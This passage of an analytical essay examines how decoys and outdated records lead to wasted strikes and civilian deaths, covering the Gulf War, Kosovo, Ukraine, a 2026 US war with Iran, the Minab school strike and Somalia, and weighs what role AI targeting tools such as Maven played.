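Prices also leave out how long it takes to replace a weapon. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), a republished New York Times report, says that US forces fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles in the war with Iran, roughly ten times what the Pentagon buys in a year. At that rate of purchase, replacing ten Tomahawks fired at decoys would take more than a month. US forces also used about 1,100 long-range stealth cruise missiles, nearly as many as they have left.

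A strike by aircraft also puts crews at risk. In *La fureur tombée du ciel*, a study for the French institute Ifri, Noël and Tenenbaum (2026) count nearly 19,000 sorties and some 24,000 targets over 40 days of the air campaign. At that average, each decoy used up about four-fifths of a sortie. Short-range air defences still threatened aircraft at low altitude, and Iranian drones and ballistic missiles could reach the bases the aircraft flew from. Firing a cruise missile from a ship avoids most of that danger but uses up a scarcer weapon.

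A weapon fired at a decoy also can't be used against a real target. Suppose a commander has ten missiles left and faces 20 launcher-like objects, 8 of them real. Firing at ten of the objects at random will destroy about four launchers and leave four. If a radar check improves the choice so that six of the ten chosen objects are real, only two launchers survive, for the same $30 million in missiles.

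Hitting a probable decoy can still be sensible. US forces used more than 1,300 Patriot interceptors in the war, over two years' production at the 2025 rate. If a suspected launcher has a 40% chance of being real and is about to fire at a city, it may be worth using a spare guided bomb on it. The attacker should still record the target as a suspected launcher, because deciding to fire is not evidence that it was real.

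### Iraq, Kosovo and Ukraine

In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircrews reported destroying around 80 Iraqi mobile missile launchers, and special forces claimed about 20 more. The US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed even one. It concluded that most, if not all, of the objects the aircraft hit were decoys, tanker trucks or other things that looked like launchers on the aircraft's sensors. People identified these targets, often at night, using infrared or radar displays.

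The survey's staff had access to military records and no obvious reason to belittle the Air Force, so their finding is strong evidence that the claims were wrong. It doesn't show how many of the objects were decoys, and any that were tanker trucks may have had civilian drivers.

The search may still have reduced missile launches, even if it destroyed few launchers. Iraq launched about five missiles a day in the first ten days and a little over one a day afterwards, perhaps partly because crews had to spend more time hiding.

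The dispute over Kosovo in 1999 is harder to settle because one side counted successful strikes and the other counted destroyed equipment. That September, NATO reported successful strikes on 93 tanks, 153 armoured personnel carriers and 389 artillery pieces and mortars. Barry and Thomas's *The Kosovo Cover-Up* (Newsweek, 2000) described an unpublished US Air Force investigation that verified the destruction of only 14 tanks, 18 armoured personnel carriers and 20 artillery pieces. Investigators who searched Kosovo on foot and by helicopter found evidence for 58 of the 744 strikes that NATO treated as confirmed.

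NATO's assessors also used cockpit video, satellite images and witness accounts, and argued that Serbian forces had removed many damaged vehicles before anyone could inspect them. This is plausible, since armies recover tanks when they can. The count of 14 tanks is therefore best read as a minimum, and NATO's figure of 93 relies on evidence that often came from the air, so the difference between them doesn't show how many decoys were hit.

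Serbian forces used decoys. Newsweek described a fake bridge made of plastic sheeting, which NATO bombed repeatedly, and fake guns made from logs on old truck wheels. Pilots identified many of the targets, usually while flying high to avoid air defences, and there is no sign that an image classifier identified any.

The best-known case from Ukraine concerns wooden copies of HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher. *Ukraine lures Russian missiles with decoys of U.S. rocket system* (Hudson, Washington Post, 2022) cites Ukrainian officials who said the copies had drawn at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles within a few weeks. Russian drone operators reportedly spotted the decoys and passed on their positions, so the error seems to have been human. The missile count comes from officials who wanted the decoys to look effective, and a missile that lands near a decoy may have had another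 target. But a US diplomat said Russia had claimed to have hit more HIMARS than the United States had sent, which is a fairly good sign that Russia overcounted its hits.

Russia also has inflatable decoy tanks and air-defence launchers. It is hard to find reliable counts of the Ukrainian weapons fired at them, or evidence of whether a person or a model chose the targets. Videos don't supply this information, because neither army has much reason to publish footage of its strikes on decoys.

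### Dummy launchers in Iran

On 3 April 2026, five weeks into the war with Iran, the New York Times reported on US intelligence assessments of Iran's missile force. Daily News Egypt's *Iran rehabilitates missile sites within hours of strikes, US intelligence says* reports that American officials were uncertain how many of the destroyed targets were real launchers rather than dummies. Their pre-war count of launchers was also imprecise, particularly for those in caves and bunkers. The Zambian Observer's *U.S. Intelligence*, a summary of the Times report, says Iran had deployed significant numbers of decoys.

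i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes* goes further and says that many of the sites struck are believed to have held dummy installations. That may be true, but officials who can't tell how many launchers were real can't give much support to any particular share.

Several estimates of the surviving launchers appeared between early April and mid-May. The April figures come from a CNN report by Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues, *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*. The Washington Post published one of the May figures, which the Oman Observer repeats in *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*.

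| Reported in 2026 | Launchers left | What the estimate counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early April | About 50% | US estimate; may include buried launchers | Britzky and colleagues |
| Early April | 20–25% | Israeli estimate of operational launchers; excludes buried ones | Britzky and colleagues |
| Early May | About 75% | US intelligence on mobile launchers | Oman Observer |
| 12 May | About 70% | US intelligence on mobile launchers | The Philadelphia Inquirer |

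Both April estimates could be right if Iran had 100 launchers before the war and 50 survived, with 25 to 30 of the survivors buried.

The rise to 70% or more in May is harder to explain. Iran had been digging out and repairing launchers, but the US figure for April may already have included the buried ones. Analysts may also have found that some "destroyed" launchers were decoys. Suppose Iran began with 200 launchers and analysts recorded 100 as destroyed. If 40 of those were decoys, 140 launchers survived, or 70%. But repairing 40 damaged launchers would give the same result, and an error in the pre-war total could also change the percentage. We therefore can't tell from the rise how many decoys the attackers hit.

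US officials said the campaign had succeeded. A Pentagon spokesman called CNN's report "completely wrong", and Defense Secretary Hegseth had said in March that Iranian missile attacks on US forces were down 90%. As in 1991, a lower rate of fire could mean that launchers were destroyed, buried or hidden. Britzky and colleagues report that Iranian crews had some success firing and then moving. The Spokesman-Review's *Iran has limited the impact of US strikes, intelligence says* adds that Iran moved launchers between sites, so analysts could also count the same launcher twice.

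In November, US officials still had low confidence in their estimate that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026). The estimate covers missiles, not launchers, so it doesn't update the table. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of Iran's military, said such estimates can be extremely uncertain even with all the classified information, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran has up to 2,500 missiles despite US-Israel strikes*.

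These accounts don't specify whether a person or a model identified the dummy launchers as real. US forces used Maven in the war, and Noël and Tenenbaum describe AI-assisted targeting in general terms, but this doesn't connect a classifier to a particular strike. A decoy may have fooled a detector, an analyst or both, or the location may have come from an informant or an old file.

### Aircraft painted on the ground

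On 4 March 2026 the Israeli military published an infrared video of a strike on what it said was an Iranian Mi-17 helicopter. Some viewers argued that the helicopter was a painting because its rotor blades looked the same after the explosion as before. Others pointed to how the smoke moved. In a note attached to one post, users wrote that a painting could hardly reproduce the heat pattern, including the cool shadows.

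Neither side's argument is conclusive. Paint can show up in infrared because dark and light surfaces warm differently in the sun, so a clear silhouette doesn't prove that the helicopter was real. Cool shadows are better evidence of a solid object, but a light patch of paint could look like a cool shadow at a single moment. Unchanged blades would be suspicious in a sharp image taken after the smoke had cleared, but this video is grainy.

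Manojlović (2026), in *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI*, found no official confirmation that the helicopter was a decoy. An independent analysis of the video that includes the location and satellite images from before and after the strike is also hard to find, so the claim remains unconfirmed. The video doesn't show whether a person or software identified the helicopter.

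A second image caused much of the confusion. It appeared to show a crater between two fighter jets painted on the ground at an Iranian airbase. Islam's *Image claiming U.S. struck painted fighter jets at an Iranian base* reports that one Facebook post of it drew more than 224,000 reactions. Google's detection tool found a watermark showing that a Google AI model had generated the image. AFP's fact-checkers also noticed that the jets were identical and far too large for the nearby buildings. Fact Crescendo's *Iran Did Not Confirm Painted Aircraft Decoys in Viral “Satellite” Images* found no evidence for the claim that Iran had admitted to painting decoys.

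The fake picture shows a different scene, so it doesn't settle the dispute about the helicopter. The tactic itself is plausible, since satellite images from 2023 showed that Russia had painted the outline of a bomber on the ground at Engels air base, where it also laid tyres on real aircraft.

### How assessors can tell what burned

A damage assessment usually begins with footage from the weapon or another aircraft, which may show little more than an accurate hit, even if the target was a decoy.

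A secondary explosion, which follows the weapon's own blast, can suggest that the target held fuel or missiles, and so is evidence of a real launcher. But an empty launcher may not cause one, and the explosion could come from a drum of fuel that the enemy put inside a decoy, or from a civilian fuel lorry.

Wreckage is better evidence, because rubber and plywood burn away while a real launcher leaves axles, an engine and a heavy frame. In a satellite image with a resolution of 30 cm, a metre-long engine block is only about three pixels long, so assessors may need a drone or someone on the ground. They also need to look before the enemy clears the site. Wrecks of large aircraft are easier to see from space. A C-130 transport plane is about 30 m long, or 100 pixels at that resolution, and United24 Media reports that satellite images appeared to confirm the destruction of two at Shiraz in March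 2026. Even a clear wreck doesn't show whether the aircraft could still fly before the strike.

Comparing images from several dates can reveal other errors. Iran returned some underground launchers to service within hours of a strike, so a correct morning assessment of "entrance blocked" may be out of date by evening. By May, US intelligence judged about 90% of Iran's underground missile facilities to be at least partly operational again. If an assessor had recorded each blocked tunnel as "launchers destroyed," a second image taken a few days later could have corrected the error.

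### When a struck decoy becomes a training label

A wrong damage assessment can also affect the next model. Developers need labelled images of launchers, and a file marked "launcher, destroyed" looks like a reliable source. If the object was a decoy, its pre-strike image enters the training set as a confirmed launcher, and retraining teaches the model to give similar decoys higher scores.

Suppose an armed force strikes 100 objects that its detector labelled "launcher", of which 60 are real and 40 are decoys. Assessors recognise only 10 of the decoys. The archive then lists 90 "confirmed" launchers, a third of them fake, and the detector's precision appears to be 90% when it was really 60%.

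Using the same archive to test the next model makes the problem harder to find. A model that accepted all 60 launchers and rejected the 30 unrecognised decoys would appear to have missed 30 of 90 launchers, a recall of 67%. A model that accepted everything would score 100%, so the developers would probably choose the worse model.

This is only a risk so far, since there appears to be no documented case of it happening to a military model. But armed forces rarely disclose their training data, and the Iranian assessments show that the first step, a strike record that mixes launchers with dummies, can happen on a large scale.

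Developers can reduce the risk by storing the evidence with each label. They should record "struck, identity unconfirmed" separately from "launcher, wreckage inspected", and count only the second as confirmed in training or testing. When later evidence exposes a decoy, someone has to correct the old label and find every model trained on it. The decoy is then useful as a negative example, of which developers have very few.

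Strict rules also bias the training data. If developers accept only strikes that caused secondary explosions, their examples will mostly be launchers that were loaded with missiles or full of fuel. The model may then learn to recognise a launcher with a missile on its rails and miss an empty one on its way to reload. Adding launchers identified by other means, such as capture or long drone observation, would help correct that bias.

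## Civilian deaths and the part classification played in them

An army can replace a missile wasted on a decoy, but a strike on a family's car or a school mislabeled as a target kills people who had no part in the fighting. Finding the source of the error is then urgent, because the remedy depends on whether the label came from a detector, an analyst who jumped to a conclusion, or an outdated database entry.

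To attribute a death to a classifier, an investigator has to establish that a model was in use, what it output, that somebody relied on the output, and that the strike wouldn't have happened without it. Public statements rarely establish more than the first of these. According to Amnesty International, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed on 11 March 2026 that his forces were using advanced AI tools to process data on the operations in Iran. His statement covers a campaign of thousands of strikes and doesn't connect a model to any one of them.

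The exact output matters because a detector can be right and still contribute to a wrongful death. For example, it may correctly label a car "vehicle" before a commander wrongly decides that the driver is an enemy. Reliance on the software can be hard to see, because people may also rely on the absence of a warning if they assume the software would have given one. If an analyst had reported the same car ten seconds earlier, the detection probably changed nothing.

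People often confuse this test with the claim that better software would have prevented a strike. That claim can be true even if no model made an error or nobody used a model.

### A car in Kabul

On 29 August 2021 an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in Kabul and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) attributes the strike to misidentification. The people who made the error were looking for a white Toyota linked to a planned bombing, and they followed this one for about eight hours. They mistook the driver's stops, and the water containers he loaded, for signs of an attack.

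Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike that autumn. He blamed errors in carrying it out, poor communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes). He found no violation of the law of war.

There is no public evidence that a model labelled the car, so the case does not meet the first condition of the test. A detector would probably have labelled the car, people and containers correctly anyway. People misinterpreted what those objects meant together, and a classifier can't determine from an image whether a closed container holds water or explosives.

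The video showed a child near the car about two minutes before the launch, though Said thought this was easy to miss. A detector might also have helped by putting a box around the child to draw someone's attention. Maven's model later found the shepherd in old footage, but nobody seems to have published a similar test on the Kabul video.

### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 m away, a farm labourer named Barakat was getting a lift home from two friends after a day's work at an olive press. Helicopters attacked their vehicle. The friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

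*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) combines what Barakat told NPR, the US radio network, with a disclosure in Katrina Manson's book. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound when Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander then called in the attack.

Of the public cases, this one comes closest to passing the test. If nobody had seen the vehicle before the model flagged it, nobody had a reason to attack it until then. But a helicopter crew might have noticed it a minute later anyway, and the claim about Maven comes from one book. The time and place make it reasonable to think the vehicle in the book is Barakat's, but only the mission's records could confirm it.

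Even if all of that is right, Maven may not have misclassified anything. If its output was "vehicle", it worked as its developers intended, and the detection would count as a success in a test. Somebody then had to decide, at night and during a raid, that the men inside were a threat. A detector with higher recall finds more of the vehicles present, so a commander has more such decisions to make, which is dangerous unless someone has the time and the sensors to check who is in each vehicle.

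### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and its grounds. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside the base's perimeter. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame, but weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran doesn't have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

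The death toll varies by source, and several figures come from outlets that support one side or relay another report. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) summarises New York Times reporting. *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relays Iran's Press TV. Tehran Times' *Massie forces House vote to impeach Hegseth over Iran war* comes from an Iranian outlet.

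| Source | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| Tehran Times | 156 or more | About 120 |
| Livingstone, from UN and Iranian officials | At least 168 | More than 100 under the age of 12 |
| Sputnik | 168 | 123 aged 7 to 12 |
| ARY News | 182 | 168 pupils |

ARY News gives the highest toll, 168 pupils and 14 teachers, but it probably mistook the total for the number of pupils, since other sources give 168 as the total, including teachers and parents. In March, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* quoted a journalist who said that only Iranian government sources had confirmed any toll. That objection is now much weaker, because accounts from outside Iran also put the toll above 150, including about 120 children.

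The school was on the target list because the US military's database still recorded it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images had shown otherwise for years. Amnesty's analysis, which Livingstone cites, dates the wall between the school and the base to between 2013 and 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the database that planners use to develop targets, so the note never reached the planners. The Decoder reports that the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. People reviewed the building several times, but no one corrected the entry.

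The New York Times reported that the images used for the strike were seven years old. The age of the images alone doesn't account for the error, because an image from 2019 would already have shown the wall, the separate entrance and probably the pitch. Either nobody looked closely at the images, or somebody did and trusted the database entry instead.

### What AI did at Minab

Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation gave Bloomberg the fullest account so far, which the Los Angeles Times carried. Planners entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and it appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. Work on target lists took several minutes, whereas it had taken staff hours in earlier wars. Some people at Central Command also expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why.

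Palantir denies that it was responsible for the data in the system or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and says there is no evidence that its software caused the error. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said that users often form their own ideas of what such software does. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published six months before the officials' account, Albergotti (2026) also blamed the error on the people who had compiled and checked the target list.

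All of these accounts trace the wrong label to the database, but they differ over whether the people who trusted the software to catch the mistake had good reason to. A contract may make the customer responsible for checking the data, but a hurried officer who sees a target on the screen with no warning beside it can easily assume that somebody has checked.

Maven was in use, and its recommended targets included the site. The investigators said some people relied on it too much. But nothing public indicates that an image classifier examined the school, let alone labelled it a naval facility. The strike might well have happened without Maven, since the site had been in the target database for years. Slower preparation might have given someone time to notice the school, although earlier reviewers had more time and didn't correct the entry.

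Cuts to the staff who protect civilians also removed a chance to catch the error. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. The officials don't know whether a review would have been enough. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that current and former officials think the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the previous year, but that doesn't settle what would have happened at Minab.

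The Pentagon had published no findings on the causes of the strike by late November 2026, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which relayed The Atlantic on 22 November. ARY News reported that the Pentagon had "accepted responsibility" in March, but it was describing a leaked preliminary inquiry, not a public admission.

### An old record and a new wall

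A misread image and an outdated record need different remedies. When a classifier misreads an image, developers can add examples and retrain it. The Minab label may have been right when someone first entered it, but no one updated it when the building's use changed. Even a perfect launcher detector would have missed that error, because it isn't built to recognize schools.

Change detection, which compares images from two dates, could have caught it. A wall 30 cm thick is only one pixel wide in a satellite image with 30 cm pixels, but with the sun at 45°, a 2.5 m high wall casts a shadow about eight pixels wide along its whole length. A new pitch with painted lines would be even easier to see.

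The result depends on which images the software compares. The wall was up by 2017, so comparing images from 2019 and 2026 could have shown almost no change. The older image has to date from when an analyst first classified the site. Most target records can't be checked this way unless they include that image or at least its date.

Someone also has to request the comparison. According to Albergotti, reviewers look over targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send any that seem odd for a pixel-by-pixel comparison. Reviewers who see nothing odd therefore don't request it, even though it might show them something they missed. Comparing images of every fixed target would avoid this, but most sites change over ten years, so analysts would have to sort through many changes such as new sheds and car parks.

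The former officials in Albergotti's article also argue that AI probably wouldn't have made this error. A computer can compare thousands of images and search public records, and Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings, so the argument is plausible for software built and instructed to do both. But in February, the US military's most advanced targeting software contained the old entry and apparently gave no warning.

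The 2019 note also shows that a person had already found the change the software would have been meant to detect. If a program had found it instead and stored its finding in the same unconnected tool, the missiles would still have hit the school.

Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work says the new functions have already caught some anomalies. A useful trial would mix unchanged sites with sites known to have changed, including Minab as its record stood in February, and count how many of each the software flags.

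### Somalia after Maven arrived

US forces brought Maven, an AI targeting system, to Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi's investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, published in November 2026, finds that strikes and civilian harm increased after Maven's introduction, and finds no evidence that it reduced harm. Supporters of AI targeting base their argument on a strike it might have prevented.

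Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists 302 declared US actions and 99 alleged incidents of civilian harm since 2007, with an estimated 91 to 167 civilian deaths. The range is wide because the count relies on local reports, which can conflict. Identifying whose aircraft carried out a strike is also getting harder, and in 2024 Airwars added a category for unknown international forces.

The increase itself is easy to believe. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 48 strikes in President Obama's eight years (about 6 a year) and 219 in Trump's first term (about 55 a year). But Trump took office eleven months before Maven arrived, and in March 2017 he loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, which had previously required near certainty that no civilians would die. More frequent strikes and looser rules would both be expected to raise civilian deaths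 even without Maven.

Total deaths can also rise while the average strike becomes less deadly. The Nation cites an estimate that 11 strikes under President George W. Bush killed up to 55 civilians, or up to 5 per strike. Airwars' figures for the whole campaign come to between 0.3 and 0.6 civilian deaths per declared action. The two sources count differently, so the comparison doesn't establish a trend and isn't evidence in Maven's favour. But we can't infer from a rise in deaths that accuracy fell unless we know how many strikes there were and which rules they followed.

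It is also unclear how much anyone in Somalia relied on the software. The early users Manson described to Hendrix soon gave up on it because its labels flickered. If many analysts did the same, Maven may have had little effect on the first strikes after December 2017.

A fairer comparison would be between strikes in which analysts used Maven and strikes in which they didn't, all from the same months, under the same rules and against similar targets. Nobody outside the government can make this comparison, because the military keeps secret which strikes Maven supported. Shabibi's analysis is therefore good evidence against the claim that AI made the Somali campaign visibly safer for civilians, but weak evidence that AI made it more dangerous.

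On 1 April 2018, four months after Maven arrived in Somalia, an American drone struck near El Buur. US Africa Command announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians, according to The Intercept (2019). A year later it admitted that a woman and a child had died. The two, Luul and her daughter Mariam, had been travelling in a pickup truck with mattresses in the back. According to Pulitzer Center (2023), a Pentagon investigation found that those involved had followed standard procedures. The public record does not show whether Maven labelled the truck or anyone in it.

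### How many deaths come from misidentification

Better identification software can prevent only the deaths that misidentification causes. Larry Lewis of CNA, an American research organisation, has long studied misidentification as a cause of civilian harm, but it is hard to find a current figure for the share of that harm it causes, particularly in AI-supported strikes.

Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism examined 884 US and coalition air operations in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia between 2007 and May 2025 and counted at least 3,336 civilians killed or wounded, according to Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*. Axadle's summary doesn't break down the casualties by cause. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official who worked on civilian protection, said that failures to identify civilians contributed to many of the deaths in attacks at night and around dawn.

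Bryant's explanation covers two problems that a better classifier of fighters would not help with. A suspect is easier to find at night because he is at home, but his children are home too. The attackers may identify him correctly but fail to notice the family, or they may know about the family and attack anyway.

Even with better identification, harmful incidents can increase if the number of strikes rises enough. Suppose misidentification causes 40 of every 100 harmful incidents and new software prevents half of those. With the same number of strikes, incidents fall from 100 to 80. If the software also lets the command strike twice as often, they rise to 160. Albergotti, who is otherwise sympathetic to the technology, shares this worry.

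### Records that would settle the question

Most of the uncertainty about these cases comes from secrecy. Armed forces could resolve much of it with records their software already keeps or could easily keep.

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Models and versions running during the mission | Whether a model was in use |
| Each detection, with its time, class, score and threshold | What the model output |
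| Images and warnings on the reviewer's screen, and how long it was open | Whether anyone relied on the output |
| Times at which people first reported the object | Whether the strike would have happened anyway |

For Barisha, comparing when a person first reported the vehicle with when Maven detected it might be enough to tell whether the detection mattered. If the person's report came first, the detection probably made no difference. The class and score would show whether Maven output "vehicle" or something more threatening. An investigator could also rerun the same version of the model on the video, but only if someone had kept both.

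For Minab, investigators would need a log of every check the software ran, including those that raised no warning. A log of warnings alone can't show whether the software checked the site and found nothing or never checked it. The investigators would also need the history of the database entry, including who opened it, when, and which image they saw. Even without the images, a list of the strikes that Maven supported in Somalia would allow the comparison that is now impossible.

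A log records the same "approve" click whether the reviewing officer studied the image or trusted the label, so investigators still have to interview people. They have done this for Minab, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full set of scores could help an opponent learn what a detector misses. But this is a poor reason for refusing to say whether a model was used, or how it classified a car that burned seven years ago. Inspectors with security clearances could examine the rest and publish their conclusions.

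### What survivors get

A survivor usually needs an investigation before anything else, and the command that carried out the strike often conducts it. In March, Central Command appointed a general from outside the command to investigate the Minab school strike. Officials said in September that the report had been almost complete for months. By October, advisers to Defense Secretary Hegseth were planning to withhold it at least until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

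Congress has tried to force its release. In June, senators sought to block Hegseth's travel funds until he submitted the investigation (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). The House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to a committee within 30 days of completing it. That deadline is weak because the 30 days don't start while the investigation is "ongoing".

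UN investigators concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. They found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". Their report isn't binding, though Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that it could support later cases in international courts. The finding doesn't depend on AI's role, because the United States had the same duty to verify the target whether the old label reached planners on paper or through Maven.

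The US military acknowledges fewer civilian casualties than it investigates. As of early 2020, Africa Command had accepted only two from more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia, the woman and child at El Buur, according to The Intercept (2020). In the first half of 2019 alone, its own documents recorded seven reports of attacks that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians.

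AFRICOM uses a "preponderance of evidence" standard, meaning harm must be more likely than not. Under this standard, it found insufficient evidence for reports that strikes near the town of Jamaame in November 2025 had killed 10 to 12 civilians. It confirmed the strikes but didn't say whether it had interviewed survivors, relatives or hospital staff, according to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes*. There was also fighting on the ground, so some of the doubt may be justified, but families in Jamaame can't obtain the drone video that might resolve it.

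The United States can make condolence payments without admitting legal liability. It offered them to relatives of the people killed in Kabul, but payments for the other strikes are hard to confirm. Sputnik reports that Iran says it has begun legal action in the United States and four European countries over Minab. However, the American government is largely immune from combat claims in its own courts.

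None of this has to wait for a finding on what a classifier did, since a family's loss is the same whether a model or a person assigned the label. Barakat's dispute with the US military is over whether it harmed him at all. The military rejected his claim, opened a second review after NPR investigated, and has never released the result.
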